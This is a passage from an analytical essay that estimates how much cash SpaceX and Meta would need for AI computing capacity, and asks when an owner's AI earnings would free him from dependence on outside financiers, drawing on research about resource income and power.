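| New capacity each year | Cash needed | Compared with SpaceX's cash | Compared with Meta's cash |
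|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | $80 billion | 2.1 times | 0.7 times |
| 5 GW | $200 billion | 5.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 8 GW | $320 billion | 8.3 times | 2.8 times |

If SpaceX spent all of this cash on AI, it could build about one gigawatt a year. But it also spends about $3.2 billion a quarter on rockets, satellites and other projects, which leaves enough for about 0.6 gigawatts a year. Meta could build almost three gigawatts a year, or two if it kept paying shareholders as much as in 2025. It would build less than that because it also has to spend capital on maintaining its social networks.

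SpaceX's cash flow will probably rise. It expects revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. In the third quarter of 2026, its cash from operations was about two-thirds of its revenue. At the same rate, $35 billion of revenue a quarter would produce roughly $92 billion of cash a year, enough for 2.3 gigawatts. Musk plans to add at least ten gigawatts in 2027, so outsiders would have to pay for most of them.

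How soon an owner can do without outside money depends on how much each existing gigawatt earns and how fast he wants to grow. Suppose each gigawatt earns m billion dollars a year after running costs, and a new one costs $40 billion. If he reinvests everything, his capacity grows by the fraction m/40 each year. For capacity to double every year, each gigawatt must earn back its full cost in a year. SpaceX's payback claim, if it were true of the whole business, would mean that the company could double each year without borrowing.

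Growing from 3 gigawatts to 13 in one year would cost $400 billion, so each of the original three would have to earn $133 billion that year. No contract so far comes near that. An owner who already has 13 gigawatts would need each to earn only about $25 billion a year to add eight more, about $15 billion to add five, and about $6 billion to add two. The AI business's $11.6 billion a year comes to about $7.5 billion per gigawatt, which would be enough to add two.

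These sums ignore the cost of replacing old chips, which the owner can delay for a few years but not indefinitely. At $5 billion to $7.5 billion per gigawatt, replacing the hardware in 13 gigawatts would cost $65 billion to $98 billion a year. If he earned $7.5 billion per gigawatt, replacement could take nearly all his cash. If he earned $25 billion or more per gigawatt, he could replace his chips and still add several gigawatts a year.

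Financial analysts don't seem to expect SpaceX to do without borrowing soon. Gerut cites estimates that put its capital expenditure at $197.4 billion in 2028 and its debt at $350 billion in 2029. These estimates predate the third-quarter results, so they may be out of date. Hargreaves Lansdown is more optimistic and thinks SpaceX could fund itself by 2028, but that would require rents to stay high while the company increased its capacity several times over.

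### When financiers' power might expire

A financier has the most power while the owner is still building the system. If the finished system earns enough to pay for its successor, the owner no longer needs outside money. The financier may still hold votes or debt, but he can't threaten to withhold funding for the next computing cluster. The owner might reach this point just as his AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

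*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about workers and citizens. It compares AI with oil and argues that when governments and companies can earn money from AI instead of from people's work, they have less reason to invest in those people or listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) likewise argues that states and markets serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could remove that need. This reasoning extends to investors, whom an owner has a reason to please only while he needs their money.

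Political scientists disagree about whether oil income makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries with large oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that their rulers didn't need taxes, and so didn't need taxpayers' consent. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. An independent income may make it easier to ignore other people without causing a ruler to do so.

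Replacing its own workers with AI would save an AI company relatively little. If SpaceX's AI business saved everything it spends on research and development, about $8.8 billion a year at the second-quarter rate, it could buy about a fifth of a gigawatt of computing capacity. An owner would make far more by selling AI labour to other companies. Within his own company, replacing workers would have a larger effect on his control, because he also needs the cooperation of employees who can refuse orders, as Microsoft's threat to hire OpenAI's staff showed in 2023.

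One objection to the timing argument is that competition will erode the profits. David Cahn of Sequoia argued in *AI's $600B Question* (2024) that rented computing was becoming a commodity, which customers buy from whoever is cheapest, so its price would fall towards the cost of providing it. In 2026 SpaceX could instead raise rents because computing was scarce. But its contracts are short, so a fall in prices would reach it just as quickly. If the annual rent on 13 gigawatts fell by $10 billion per gigawatt, SpaceX would lose $130 billion a year, enough to build more than three gigawatts.

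*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives a reason to expect profits to last longer for companies that train leading models. These models cost a great deal to develop but comparatively little to run for each additional customer, which favours a few large companies. This would help SpaceX if Grok became a leading model, but so far rivals have overshadowed it, as Sriram notes, and most of SpaceX's AI revenue is rent.

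Spending needs might also keep rising as fast as profits. An owner who reinvests only his own earnings may fall behind competitors who also raise outside money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a single training cluster could cost a trillion dollars and draw about 100 gigawatts by 2030. That is nearly nine times Meta's 2025 cash from operations. Meta's spending supports this objection, since the company earned more than enough to pay for its data centres in 2025, but its plans for 2026 would use up nearly all of that margin.

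So if the race continues, financiers keep some power over the expansion of even a very profitable company. They would lose it if the owner decided that his existing AI was good enough for his purposes, or if his competitors could no longer raise money either. The second possibility seemed plausible in October 2026. NDTV Profit reports that insuring SpaceX's debt against default then cost 2.66% of the insured amount per year, a price more typical of companies without an investment-grade rating. SpaceX still got its chip financing, while lenders were pulling back from companies that only rent out AI computing. A shortage of credit could therefore leave a well-funded owner with fewer rivals to keep up with and less need to borrow.

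Investors who expected to lose this power could ask for lasting rights, such as a permanent veto over certain uses of the AI, before they paid for the next cluster. The terms SpaceX has disclosed for its shares and loans include no such rights. According to Sriram's *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing*, the chip leases SpaceX signed in October run for a little over five years from each delivery. The first deliveries are due in the first half of 2027. If SpaceX could fund itself by 2028, it would stop needing new lenders about four years before those leases ended.
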